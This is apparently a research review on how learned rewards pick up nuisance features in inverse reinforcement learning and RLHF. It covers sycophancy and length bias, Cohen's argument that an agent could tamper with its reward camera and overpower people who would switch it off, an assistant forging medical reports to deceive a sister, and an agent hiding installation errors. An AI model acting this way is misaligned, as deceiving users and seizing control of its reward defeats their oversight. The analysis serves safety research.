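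The reward was right in every training level, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same points. In another game, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, which left open whether the goal was the colour or the shape. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

For the sister's assistant, the mistake could therefore arise in two places. The reward model could depend on reassuring reports. Or it could correctly depend on the brother's health, while the assistant trained on it learned to seek reassuring reports because those had always come with high reward. In the second case, an engineer who inspected the reward model would find nothing wrong.

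In CoinRun, the agent pursued the coin much more often when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Such exceptions don't always work as well. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze with cheese near the upper right corner, and it kept heading for the corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area. In the grid worlds of Chen and colleagues, exceptions in 10% of cases often failed to correct the standard reward learner. Occasional mix-ups at the clinic therefore might or might not teach the assistant that reports and health are different things.

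### Length, style and agreement in language-model rewards

Chatbot developers also fit reward models to people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). These reward models also learn to rely on nuisance features, such as the length of an answer.

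Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). To get pairs of answers that differed in one of these features and little else, they had a language model rewrite each answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both versions had been rewritten. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

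The models disagreed with the majority of the judges on 39.4% of the pairs. On average, the features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices, so the model rewarded features that people mildly disliked. The training data may partly explain this. When only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators had preferred that answer 54.4% of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5%.

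Bharadwaj and colleagues aim for a reward model that gives each of the five features the weight people give it, which need not be zero. Reward models and people disagreed on only about 15% of the pairs that tested list formatting, because people liked lists too. Reward models also favoured sycophantic answers about as often as people did, which was in about 50% of cases. General-purpose language models acting as judges favoured them in roughly 75–85% of cases.

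To correct this, they trained the reward models further on pairs with the exaggerated answer labelled as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often models and people favoured the exaggerated answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Overall accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, stayed about the same.

### Training rewards on causes

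Other researchers have tried to train reward models to distinguish causes from nuisance features. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that an answer's score shouldn't change if only an irrelevant feature, such as its length, changes. Testing this directly would require the same answer at several lengths, so the method enforces a weaker condition by penalising the reward model during training if its scores are distributed differently for short and long answers.

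To test the method on sycophancy, researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer with 80% probability and to the rejected answer with 20% probability. After training with an ordinary reward model, the chatbot used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.67% of test prompts. The penalty reduced this share to 62.64% when applied to all answers together, and to 19.78% when applied separately to preferred and rejected answers.

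Another experiment used film reviews from IMDB. In the training data, a topic such as music appeared in all the positive reviews. The separate penalty left the least bias towards the topic, but accuracy on reviews that mentioned music fell from 73.98% to 55.73%. With the joint penalty, accuracy rose to 88.35%, but more of the bias remained than with the separate penalty.

This method requires an engineer to specify which feature is irrelevant. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the "true" causal relationship means whatever the user believes to be true. So the method could stop a reward from depending on the tone of the reports, but only after someone had decided that the sister doesn't care about tone.

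In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to ignore irrelevant features without having to list them. They ask a language model which qualities should matter for a given question, such as factual accuracy, and have it write versions of an answer in which one quality is better or worse. Training on pairs of answers that differ in one of these qualities teaches the reward model to respond to that quality. They also pair two answers with an unrelated question and label the result a "tie", which teaches the reward model to ignore differences between answers when neither is relevant.

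With one base model, the approach raised average accuracy on RewardBench to 87.84%, from 81.22% with ordinary training. An earlier data-augmentation method reached 82.54%. Accuracy on safety questions rose from 77.48% to 87.14%. But with another base model, the earlier method did better on difficult chat questions, scoring 64.80% compared with 61.73%. The approach also depends on the list of qualities, which a language model wrote. If the list included "reassures the reader", the training would strengthen the mistake.

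Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to do without either list. Their network splits its internal representation of an answer into two parts and computes the reward from only one of them. A second predictor is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, while training adjusts the network to make those predictions fail. They intend this to leave everything relevant to the preference in the part that determines the reward, and length and style in the other.

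They also added a stock opening phrase to answers, mostly preferred ones. On dialogue like that in the training data, this lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy by 11.4 percentage points and theirs by 1.7 points. Language models trained with their reward model also performed better. On familiar kinds of mathematics problem, one answered 74.0% correctly, compared with 67.8% for one trained with the ordinary reward model.

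The same experiments include a case of reward misidentification. InfoRM, a rival method that compresses the representation to filter out irrelevant information, ranked 66.1% of the familiar mathematics pairs correctly, close to the ordinary reward model's 67.9%. But the language model trained with InfoRM solved only 48.0% of the problems, down from 66.9% before reinforcement learning. Its predicted reward and actual accuracy diverged as training went on. Yang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, so another team might get better results with InfoRM.

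Their training objective cannot guarantee what the word "causal" implies. The network uses the preference labels to learn which information to keep, and the objective favours a compact representation that predicts those labels. The planted phrase did not predict them reliably, since it also appeared in some rejected answers. But nothing in the objective would exclude a feature that always accompanied the true cause, as reassurance accompanied recovery in the sister's records.

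Work from 2026 suggests the problem persists in current systems. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports sycophancy and overconfidence even in state-of-the-art reward models, and finds that some favour the writing style of particular language models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for length and formatting when the reward model is used, without changing its training. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test built from cases where people prefer the shorter or less heavily formatted response.

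Correcting one feature may also shift the problem to another. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), this can happen when a reward model relies on several correlated nuisance features that each carry some information about quality. If developers stop a chatbot from gaining reward through length, training may push it towards sycophancy or a more confident tone instead. If engineers removed the assistant's reward for encouraging phrases, the assistant might start giving the sister more confident prognoses.

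## Why do the two hypotheses fit the same behaviour, and when do they part?

The brake light, the feeding robot and the sister's assistant have the same basic structure. Something keeps the true target and another feature together while the learner is trained, and a later event separates them.

| | Brake light | Feeding robot | Brother's care |
|---|---|---|---|
| True target | Hazards that make the driver brake | Distance from spoon to mouth | The brother's health |
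| Correlated feature | Light on the dashboard | Front-to-back position of the spoon | How good the reports look |
| Source of the correlation | A hazard lasts many frames, so a driver who has just braked usually keeps braking | Nearly every recorded spoon approaches from the front | Doctors examine him and report honestly |
| Event that breaks it | The imitator drives, so its own braking controls the light | The robot moves the spoon past the mouth | The assistant writes the reports |

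The sources of the correlation differ more than the table suggests. Tien and colleagues say that a nuisance feature commonly correlates with the true one because the two share a cause, as in the car example, or because the data collection is biased. The feeding robot's data is biased, which engineers could correct by recording some spoons behind the head. The brother's case is neither, because his health itself produces the reports. Medical reports are supposed to follow a patient's health, so better data collection cannot remove the correlation. The reports and his health would separate only if someone sent the sister false reports or she came across a mistaken one.

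The events in the last row also differ. The imitator breaks the correlation just by driving, whereas the feeding robot and the assistant break it only if their learned rewards make that worthwhile. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish an agent that fails to learn any goal-directed behaviour, like the car that never brakes, from one that pursues the wrong goal, as the assistant might.

### One unknown weight

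A small model shows how wrong the learned reward must be before forging pays. Let $s$ be 1 if the brother is well and 0 if he is ill. Let $o$ measure how good the reports look, with 0 for an honest report on an ill patient and 1 for an honest report on a healthy one. Suppose the learner already knows that the sister's reward has the form

$$R = 10\,[\,w\,o + (1-w)\,s\,] - \text{effort}$$

and needs to find only $w$, the weight on experience. The outcome hypothesis is $w = 0$ and the experience hypothesis is $w = 1$. Values in between describe someone who wants some of each.

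As long as the doctors report honestly, $o = s$, and the formula becomes

$$R = 10\,[\,w\,s + (1-w)\,s\,] - \text{effort} = 10\,s - \text{effort}.$$

The weight $w$ no longer appears. If he recovers only with treatment, and treatment takes 3 units of effort, treating him is worth 7 and leaving him ill is worth 0. Under the Boltzmann choice model with $\beta = 1$, the sister therefore chooses treatment with probability $1/(1+e^{-7})$, or about 99.9%, for every value of $w$.

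So her choices can't tell the learner anything about $w$. Bayes' rule gives the effect of data $D$ on the odds between any two weights:

$$\frac{P(w_1 \mid D)}{P(w_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid w_1)}{P(D \mid w_2)} \times \frac{P(w_1)}{P(w_2)}$$

The first fraction on the right is 1, because both weights give every choice the same probability. A learner that starts by assigning the two hypotheses equal odds will still do so after a million of her decisions. Only a mismatch between report and reality could change the odds, and only if she notices it.

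This need not matter at first. In the discussion of *IRL in General Environments*, a proposal for using inverse reinforcement learning outside simplified simulations, one participant points out that a Bayesian agent never becomes certain of a person's goals when the data cannot identify them. Another asks why it would need to, if it is certain about what to do. During the year of honest reports, the assistant is certain about what to do, because treatment is the best choice under every value of $w$. It loses that certainty when it gains an option that is best under some values of $w$ but not others.

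### When forging pays

Suppose the assistant can now forge reports. Forging takes 1 unit of effort and sets $o$ to some value $k$, whatever the brother's health. The assistant has four plans:

| Plan | $s$ | $o$ | Reward | If $k = 1$ | If $k = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| Treat | 1 | 1 | $10 - 3$ | $7$ | $7$ |
| Forge | 0 | $k$ | $10wk - 1$ | $10w - 1$ | $30w - 1$ |
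| Treat and forge | 1 | $k$ | $10(wk + 1 - w) - 4$ | $6$ | $6 + 20w$ |

With $k = 1$, a forged report looks exactly as good as an honest report of recovery. Forging as well as treating then wastes effort, because it scores 6 instead of 7. Forging instead of treating scores higher than treating alone when $10w - 1 > 7$, that is, when $w > 0.8$. The switch saves 2 units of effort but loses the $10(1-w)$ that the brother's health contributes in its own right, so the assistant will make it only if it is almost completely wrong about what the sister wants.

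With $k = 3$, the forged reports look three times as good as any honest one. Adding them to treatment raises the expected score when $6 + 20w > 7$, or $w > 0.05$, so a learner that puts 95% weight on the right hypothesis about the sister is at the threshold for lying to her. Dropping the treatment raises the score further when $30w - 1 > 6 + 20w$, or $w > 0.7$. This second threshold is the same for every larger $k$, because once the assistant forges the reports, treatment no longer affects how they look. Treatment then adds only $10(1-w)$ and subtracts 3.

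An assistant with $w = 0.2$ would treat the brother and forge the reports, for a reward of 10, compared with 7 for treatment alone and 5 for forgery alone. To a sister who cares only about his health, this plan is worth 6, one unit less than honest treatment. But the model leaves out her objection to being lied to and the decisions she would make on false information. For example, she might put off a visit because she doesn't know how ill he is. If $w$ is above 0.7, the assistant doesn't treat him, and the same sister would value the result at −1.

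The thresholds also depend on how hard the real outcome is to achieve. If treatment took 9 units of effort instead of 3, an assistant with $k = 3$ would abandon treatment once $w$ exceeded 0.1. If no treatment worked, forging would beat doing nothing at any $w$ above about 0.03. So the assistant might do nothing wrong through several minor illnesses, then start lying when the brother developed a serious one.

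The low threshold of 0.05 depends on the learned reward following the same straight line up to 3. We can't check this assumption against the data, because the sister's choices only involved reports with $o$ between 0 and 1. If the learned reward levelled off at 1, a report with $k = 3$ would be worth no more than one with $k = 1$, and the threshold would go back to 0.8. Engineers could impose such a cap, but we can't count on the reward levelling off on its own, because the Reacher robot's learned reward kept rising with speed beyond anything in the recordings.

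In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar result about a different confusion. They study a learner that assigns reward to a state people value only as a step towards something else. In their example, an agent passes through an unpleasant intermediate state to reach a valuable goal, then has to wait a long time before it can try again.

For example, suppose the goal gives a reward of 100, the intermediate state gives −1, and each cycle includes a 98-step wait. A full cycle then takes 100 steps and earns 99, or 0.99 per step. If the learned reward mistakenly gives the intermediate state 5, a twentieth of the goal's reward, staying there seems to earn 5 per step, while the full cycle seems to earn 1.05. The agent stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. As with the forged reports, a small error is enough because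 the agent can get the substitute far more easily than the goal.

Marklund and colleagues' account of where the error comes from could apply to the sister, although they don't discuss experience. People often choose between short episodes based on what is likely to follow, whereas the standard method assumes that they consider only the reward within the episode. The paper proves that, with unlimited comparisons between single steps, the standard method can learn a state's future prospects as if they were its reward. When an episode ends with a good report, the brother is likely to have healthy months ahead. If the sister prefers the episode for that reason, the method may assign reward to the report itself, and $w$ comes out above zero even though she places no value on reassurance.

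One proposed remedy changes what the assistant optimises instead of correcting $w$. In a post from the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues describe path-specific objectives, under which an agent ignores the effects of its actions along chosen causal paths. They have in mind an agent's influence on a user's preferences. Here, the assistant would calculate its reward as if $o$ had stayed at the value it would have had without any action. Forging would then have a reward of $-1$, whatever $w$ is. But treatment would also get no credit for the better reports it leads to, so its reward would be only $10(1-w) - 3$. If $w$ were above 0.7, the assistant would be honest but leave the brother ill. The method also needs a causal model of the situation, and someone has to decide which paths the agent should ignore.

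### The box and the camera

The best-known argument of this kind concerns an agent that learns about its own goal from a signal. According to *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), some texts on reinforcement learning treat the reward signal and the reward function as the same thing, while others treat the signal as limited and possibly distorted information about a true reward function. Cohen and colleagues analyse an agent that treats the signal in the second way. If people send it a large reward because something in the world pleased them, it may conclude that sending the reward pleased them, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

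On Hear This Idea, Cohen develops the argument with the box and camera described earlier. He calls the box "magic" because it is never wrong about how good the world is. This assumption sets aside the problem of measuring what people care about, so that he can show that even a perfect measurement wouldn't be enough. In what he calls the distal model, reward is the number on the box, while in the proximal model it is the number the camera sees. Reward could also be something else along the chain, such as the number that travels down a wire to the agent.

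He then makes six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent.

1. It forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so seeks information that is worth its cost.
3. It does not start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
4. It can test the two models cheaply.
5. Its range of actions is rich enough that some plan would give it control over the world, and with it the source of its reward.
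6. It can defeat less capable opponents, including people, if winning is possible.

Given the first four assumptions, the agent carries out the test with the sheet of paper and adopts the proximal model. From then on, it does best by making sure that the camera always sees a high number. A sheet of paper alone would be a poor long-term plan because people would notice and switch the agent off, but under the last two assumptions the agent could stop them.

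Cohen thinks that the same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, even though the agent learns from human actions and receives no reward signal. The agent sees those actions only as a record on some machine. On a distal model, people acted to bring about good things in the world, while on a proximal model, they acted to have human-like actions recorded on that machine. The proximal model fits the agent's observations because everything it has seen people do reliably led to such a record. An agent that adopted this model would take over the machine and keep recording human-like actions. Cohen concedes that the model may be less plausible from the start than its counterpart for reward, and it does seem an odd thing to believe about people.

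### From the agent's signal to the sister's inbox

Cohen and colleagues discuss the agent's own reward, not what a person wants. In the brother's case, the chain runs from his health to the report, to his sister's satisfaction, to the score she enters in the evening, and then to the assistant's input. The proximal model places the goal at the assistant's input, whereas the experience hypothesis places it earlier in the chain, at the sister's satisfaction.

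In another of Cohen's examples, a person sits at a computer and types in how satisfied they are. The distal model, which Cohen would prefer the agent to believe, is that reward comes from the person's satisfaction. That is already a form of the experience hypothesis, so an agent could pass his test completely, with no interest in tampering with its input, and still be willing to deceive the person.

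The argument extends to the sister only if the assistant treats her goal as lying somewhere along the chain and includes her own reports and feelings among the candidates. That is a modest requirement for a system built to learn what she wants.

The experiment is a bigger difficulty. Covering the camera settles the question about the agent's own reward, but the assistant's equivalent would be to forge a report and watch what the sister does. If the forgery fools her, she will be pleased under either hypothesis, but if she discovers it, her reaction might count strongly against the experience hypothesis. So the claim that no observation can refute the wrong model does not apply to the assistant as it stands. The algebra above does support a weaker claim, that no observation can refute that model while reports and health agree.

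On the other hand, the assistant needs much less power. Cohen expects an agent to need control of the world because people would otherwise interfere. A forged report goes to the person who would interfere, and if she believes it, she has no reason to. The assistant needs only access to one inbox and a way to stop the clinic or a cousin from telling her the truth.

### Objections to the assumptions

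Some researchers deny that trained agents pursue reward at all. A host of Hear This Idea raises this objection with Cohen, citing a post by Alex Turner. On this view, training uses reward to select among agents, so the agent need not know or care about the reward. Similarly, breeding from the best of ten dogs doesn't teach any of them to want a prize. Cohen answers with the example of an agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another. To succeed, it has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what to aim for, and it could tamper with that observation.

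His reply is convincing for agents that must work out new goals as they go, but less so for agents trained on one narrow task. The objection is weaker against the argument about the sister, because her assistant has an explicit reward function fitted to her choices. That function puts some weight on the reports, whether or not the assistant understands what a reward is.

Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet few people care about that as such, which seems to be a counterexample. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and acts only on what has really happened, so it has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks. A learning algorithm with a model of the world can train on imagined situations before they occur. This is a prediction about future systems, and such training helps only where the algorithm has the right answer for the imagined situation. The assistant could easily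 model the sister receiving a forged report, but its data don't determine how much that would be worth to her, which is the answer it would need.

A short planning horizon is a more practical answer. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards has little to gain from experiments. Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world within an hour, though he adds that it might still interfere with the clock that ends the hour. A short horizon could make matters worse for the sister. Treatment takes weeks to show results, while a forged report brings relief the same evening, so an assistant that looked only a day ahead would have a reason to prefer the forgery.

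One of the hosts also suggests holding up the sheet of paper during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen points out that someone has to tell it, perhaps by pressing a button. The proximal model can then become "the number the camera sees, unless the button is pressed". Similarly, engineers could show the assistant forged reports marked as worthless, and it could learn that the sister wants reassuring reports without that mark. Each such correction leaves the distal model unchanged and makes the proximal model slightly more complicated. Cohen thinks that enough of them might make an agent disregard the proximal model, and would like to see research on it. Whether that works depends on how strongly a learner prefers simple hypotheses.

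### Which hypothesis a learner would favour

Since the data don't change the odds between the hypotheses, the assistant's behaviour is determined by the learner's prior, which is the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. Reward in the model increases linearly with $w$, so an assistant that maximises expected reward acts as if $w$ equalled its average under the prior. If the two pure hypotheses are given equal probability, that average is 0.5. The assistant then treats the brother whether $k$ is 1 or 3, but it reports honestly when $k = 1$ and forges the reports when $k = 3$, where forging gives an expected reward of 16 compared with 7 for honesty.

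A preference for simple explanations would probably be enough to choose between the two hypotheses in a case Cohen gives on Hear This Idea. A chess program could believe that it gets reward for winning, or that it is on a planet called Earth where a computer simulates the game and gives reward when it registers a win. The chess hypothesis is so much simpler that the program would never test the other. But an agent that already needs a detailed model of computers and cameras can represent the proximal model with little added complexity.

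The assistant is closer to the second kind of agent. To manage the brother's care, it must model both his illness and the reports about it, so it could treat either as the sister's goal with little added complexity. The reports are in its files, while it has to infer his health, which favours the experience hypothesis. But the outcome hypothesis needs only one variable, his health, to cover everything the sister responds to. She also responds to phone calls, test results and what a cousin tells her, and an experience hypothesis has to cover all of these, either one at a time or through some concept of what she believes.

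Any such comparison depends on how the learner represents the world. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, measure a hypothesis's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. This length depends on the programming language, and for any hypothesis, someone could design a language that gives it the shortest description. Nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable.

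Armstrong and Mindermann's main result concerns another ambiguity, the one between what people want and how well they pursue it. They argue that even in a reasonable language, the simplest explanations of a person's behaviour include absurd ones, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. Another, about as simple as the sensible explanation, is that the person wants the exact opposite and is systematically bad at getting it. They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about people, which observation alone cannot supply. This result doesn't directly favour either hypothesis about the sister, since both assume that she pursues her goal in the same way, but her case seems to call for a normative assumption too. One example is that people who ask for news of someone usually care about the person more than the news.

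Even a strong prior may not protect her. Suppose the outcome hypothesis is simpler by 10 bits, meaning that its shortest description is 10 binary digits shorter. On the usual convention, each bit halves a hypothesis's prior probability, so the odds are 1,024 to 1 against the experience hypothesis. The average $w$ is then $1/1025$, or about 0.001. Forging on top of treatment pays when

$$\frac{10\,(k-1)}{1025} > 1,$$

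that is, when $k$ is above 103.5. An assistant that could make the reports look a hundred and four times as good as an honest one would still forge them, although it was 99.9% sure that she wanted her brother to be well. A cap on the value of reports would prevent this, and so the cap may matter more than the prior.

Neural networks usually have no explicit prior. Their starting point and training procedure play that role, and the result can be a mixture of the two hypotheses. Consider a linear reward model that receives both $s$ and $o$, starts with zero weight on each and learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. While $o = s$, the two weights get identical adjustments, so the model ends up with $w = 0.5$. If the network represents the reports on a scale three times as large as the one for health, the adjustments to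 the report weight are three times as large, and that weight then multiplies a number three times as large. The reports therefore count nine times as much as health, giving $w = 9/10$, so an engineer's choice of units could determine whether the assistant treats the brother.

Real networks are not this simple, but Tien and colleagues found that they also tended to learn what is easy to compute. The Feeding network learned a simpler rule for the spoon than the true one, and the Itch Scratching network did the same for the position of the scratching tool. In both cases the recordings came mostly from one side, where the simpler rule works. The text of a report is probably easier to score than a patient's health, which suggests that a network might tend to score the reports instead. But two simulated robots are weak evidence for a claim about human goals.

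Cohen expects advanced agents to stay uncertain between hypotheses that their data cannot separate, because an agent convinced of one would perform badly if that hypothesis turned out to be wrong. As the equal prior showed, an uncertain assistant may still forge reports if it maximises expected reward. Cohen has also designed an idealised pessimistic agent. It keeps a set of the most plausible models that fit its past observations, judges each plan by the model on which that plan does worst, and asks a human mentor to act when every option looks bad.

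Suppose a pessimistic assistant keeps every value of $w$ from 0 to 1. Treatment is worth 7 at every value. With $k = 3$, treatment with forgery is worth 6 at worst and forgery alone is worth −1 at worst, both at $w = 0$. So the assistant treats the brother and reports honestly, and making the forgeries more flattering doesn't change its decision. It can decide this without finding out what the sister wants, but it has to keep the outcome hypothesis in its set, which may be impossible if its inputs contain only the text of the reports.

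## What does a reward model learn when people judge by what they see?

A mismatch between the reports and the brother's health can help the learner find $w$, the weight on experience, but only if his sister notices it. If a clinic mixes up two patients' files and she believes the good report she receives, she will approve of care that failed, and the data will record it as a success.

Suppose the assistant's records contain the brother's true condition as well as the reports. His sister compares two courses of care. In the first, treatment cures him and takes 3 units of effort. In the second, he stays ill, and forging a report that he is cured takes 1 unit. She believes both reports, so the second course looks to her like the same recovery for less effort, and she values it at 9 and the first at 7. Under the Boltzmann choice model with $\beta = 1$, she picks the second course with probability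 88%.

A learner that assumes she knew the truth will misread this choice. It gives the choice a probability of 88% under the experience hypothesis but only 0.03% under the outcome hypothesis, where the forgery is worth −1 and the treatment 7. One such choice therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the experience hypothesis by about 2,600, enough to overturn the earlier example's prior of 1,024 to 1 against it. If she had discovered the forgery and chosen the treatment, the odds would have shifted toward the outcome hypothesis by a factor of only about 8.

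In this example, the sister cares only about her brother's health. The learner reaches the wrong conclusion because it makes a false assumption about what she knew, and more choices of the same kind only make it more confident in that conclusion.

### The return as it looks to the judge

People who rate an AI system often see only part of what it did. For example, chatbot users rate an answer without seeing the web pages it draws on. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this problem for RLHF.

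In their model, the world passes through a sequence of states $\vec{s}$, with a true return $G(\vec{s})$, and the person sees a sequence of observations $\vec{o}$. She forms a belief $B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})$, which gives a probability to each sequence of states that might lie behind the observations. She then values what she saw at the return she expects under that belief:

$$(\mathbf{B} \cdot G)(\vec{o}) = \sum_{\vec{s}} B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})\, G(\vec{s})$$

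Suppose a good report leaves the sister 90% sure that her brother has recovered. If a real recovery is worth 10 to her and a faked one −10, she values the report at $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-10) = 8$. She compares two courses of events according to the Boltzmann choice model, but with these expected returns in place of the true ones.

Standard RLHF ignores the belief and treats her choices as comparisons of true returns. Lang and colleagues show that if each state always produces the same observation, the procedure learns

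$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = (\mathbf{B} \cdot G)(\vec{O}(\vec{s}))$$

up to an additive constant, where $\vec{O}(\vec{s})$ is what the person sees when $\vec{s}$ happens. $G_{\text{obs}}$ is the return as it looks to her. Unlimited data doesn't correct it, because $G_{\text{obs}}$ fits her choices perfectly. By contrast, if she saw everything, unlimited comparisons would reveal the true return up to a constant, which makes no difference to which behaviour is best.

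$G_{\text{obs}}$ gives the same value to any two courses of events that look the same. The learned reward therefore fits the experience hypothesis, even though the person who made the choices fits the outcome hypothesis.

$G_{\text{obs}}$ is an average of true returns, so it can't exceed the best return that is really possible. A report three times as good as any honest one ($k = 3$) would earn no more than a real recovery, and less if it made her suspicious. A learner that recovered $G_{\text{obs}}$ exactly would therefore have no reason to exaggerate this much, but it would still favour an ordinary forgery that she believed.

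The problem would also disappear if the person knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly about it. A sister who knew how often the assistant forged its good reports would discount them by the right amount, so her judgements would be correct on average. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A system trained on $G_{\text{obs}}$ can raise its score by making the person overestimate its results or by stopping her from underestimating them. For each course of events, Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error $E^+ = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$ and an underestimation error $E^- = \max(0,\, G - G_{\text{obs}})$. Averaged over everything that might happen under a policy $\pi$, these errors are $\bar{E}^+(\pi)$ and $\bar{E}^-(\pi)$, the true return $G$ is $J(\pi)$, and the apparent return $G_{\text{obs}}$ is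 $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$.

They then name two failures, each relative to a reference policy.

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher overestimation error than the reference and a higher apparent return.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower underestimation error than the reference but a lower true return.

Overjustification is less familiar. Their example is a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. If the student spends the whole hour proving how much work they did in the past week, the adviser is better informed, but the two have no time left to plan the next week.

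Their theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. It compares a truly optimal policy $\pi^*$ with a policy $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ that is optimal for the apparent return, where neither is optimal by the other's standard. In that case, $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$. The reason follows from the definitions, which imply that

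$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi).$$

The policy $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than $\pi^*$. The gap between apparent and true return can grow only if $\bar{E}^+$ rises, which is deceptive inflation, or $\bar{E}^-$ falls, which is overjustification.

Neither definition mentions intention, and the system need not have any concept of deceiving someone, since training selects whatever behaviour looks best. The result also applies to direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains a system on people's comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

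### An installation with a hidden error

Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with a software agent that installs a graphics driver and can then install a second package that needs it. The user sees only a log. The driver is worth 1 to the user and the second package 10, but a failed attempt at the package subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress any error message during installation. A hidden failure subtracts $5 + r$, where $r$ is how much the user minds the concealment. The earlier model of the sister did not include this kind of objection to being lied to.

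If the log mentions only the driver, either the agent stopped there or it hid a failure. The user's suspicion $p_{\text{hide}}$ is the probability they give to a hidden failure, so this log looks worth $1 - p_{\text{hide}}(5 + r)$. A visible failure is worth $1 - 5 = -4$. Hiding the error makes a difference only when the installation fails, and it looks better than showing the error if

$$1 - p_{\text{hide}}(5 + r) > -4, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p_{\text{hide}} < \frac{5}{5 + r}.$$

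With $r = 1$, hiding errors becomes unattractive to the agent only if the user is more than 83% sure of a hidden failure. With $r = 20$, the user only has to be more than 20% sure. In simulated training runs, the agent switched from hiding errors to reporting them exactly at the predicted threshold.

Two settings with $r = 1$ show both failures. In the first, the installation succeeds half the time and $p_{\text{hide}}$ is 0.5. In the second, it succeeds 10% of the time and $p_{\text{hide}}$ is 0.9.

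| Policy | True return, first setting | Apparent return, first setting | True return, second setting | Apparent return, second setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first setting, RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, a behavior called deceptive inflation. The second setting shows overjustification. The agent should stop after installing the driver, but a suspicious user would take the short log as a sign of a hidden failure. The agent therefore attempts another installation that will probably fail, just to show that it is hiding nothing.

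More suspicion is therefore not a general remedy. When the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, stopping is the best policy. Standard RLHF does not select it at any level of suspicion, because hiding errors looks the same as stopping when the installation fails and better when it succeeds.

In another of their examples, a package installs without producing any message unless the agent asks for a long log, which the user would rather not read. A trusting user assumes that silence means success, so the agent learns to skip the installation. With a distrustful user, it learns to produce the log. By skipping the installation, the agent misleads the trusting user without sending a false message. An assistant could mislead a sister in the same way if she assumes that all is well when she hears nothing.

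### What feedback leaves open

One fix is to tell the learner what the person could see and what she would have believed. Lang and colleagues ask how much the learner could then infer from her choices, given unlimited data and perfect knowledge of $B$.

Her choices depend on the true return only through $\mathbf{B} \cdot G$. Any change to $G$ that averages to zero under her beliefs, whatever she observes, leaves every choice probability the same. These changes form the kernel of $\mathbf{B}$, written $\ker \mathbf{B}$. But not every change is possible, because a return is a sum of rewards for the states along the way. If $\Gamma$ is the operation that turns a reward function into returns, its image, $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$, contains all the returns that can arise as such sums. The theorem states that her feedback determines $G$ up to an additive constant and an element of

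$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma,$$

which Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity. It is a case of partial identifiability, the term that *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses for several rewards being equally plausible given the same feedback.

Two states that look alike are enough to produce it. Suppose the brother is either well or ill with a faked recovery, and both states produce the same good report. The sister is 90% sure he is well, and the learner knows this. Her feedback shows that she values the report at 8, so

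$$0.9\,R(\text{well}) + 0.1\,R(\text{faked}) = 8.$$

The true values, 10 for his real recovery and −10 for a faked one, satisfy this equation. So do 8 and 8, which is the experience hypothesis, and 0 and 80, which would make faking his recovery the best thing the assistant could do. The learner can lower the value of the real recovery by one point and raise the value of the faked one by nine, and still predict the same choices from her.

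The pair 8 and 8 is $G_{\text{obs}}$, which will usually be among the candidates. If she considers only events that could have produced what she saw, $G_{\text{obs}}$ has the same value for all of them. Averaging over those events therefore leaves it unchanged, and it predicts the same choices as $G$. The learner can exclude $G_{\text{obs}}$ only if no reward function over states could produce it, or if something besides her feedback favors another candidate.

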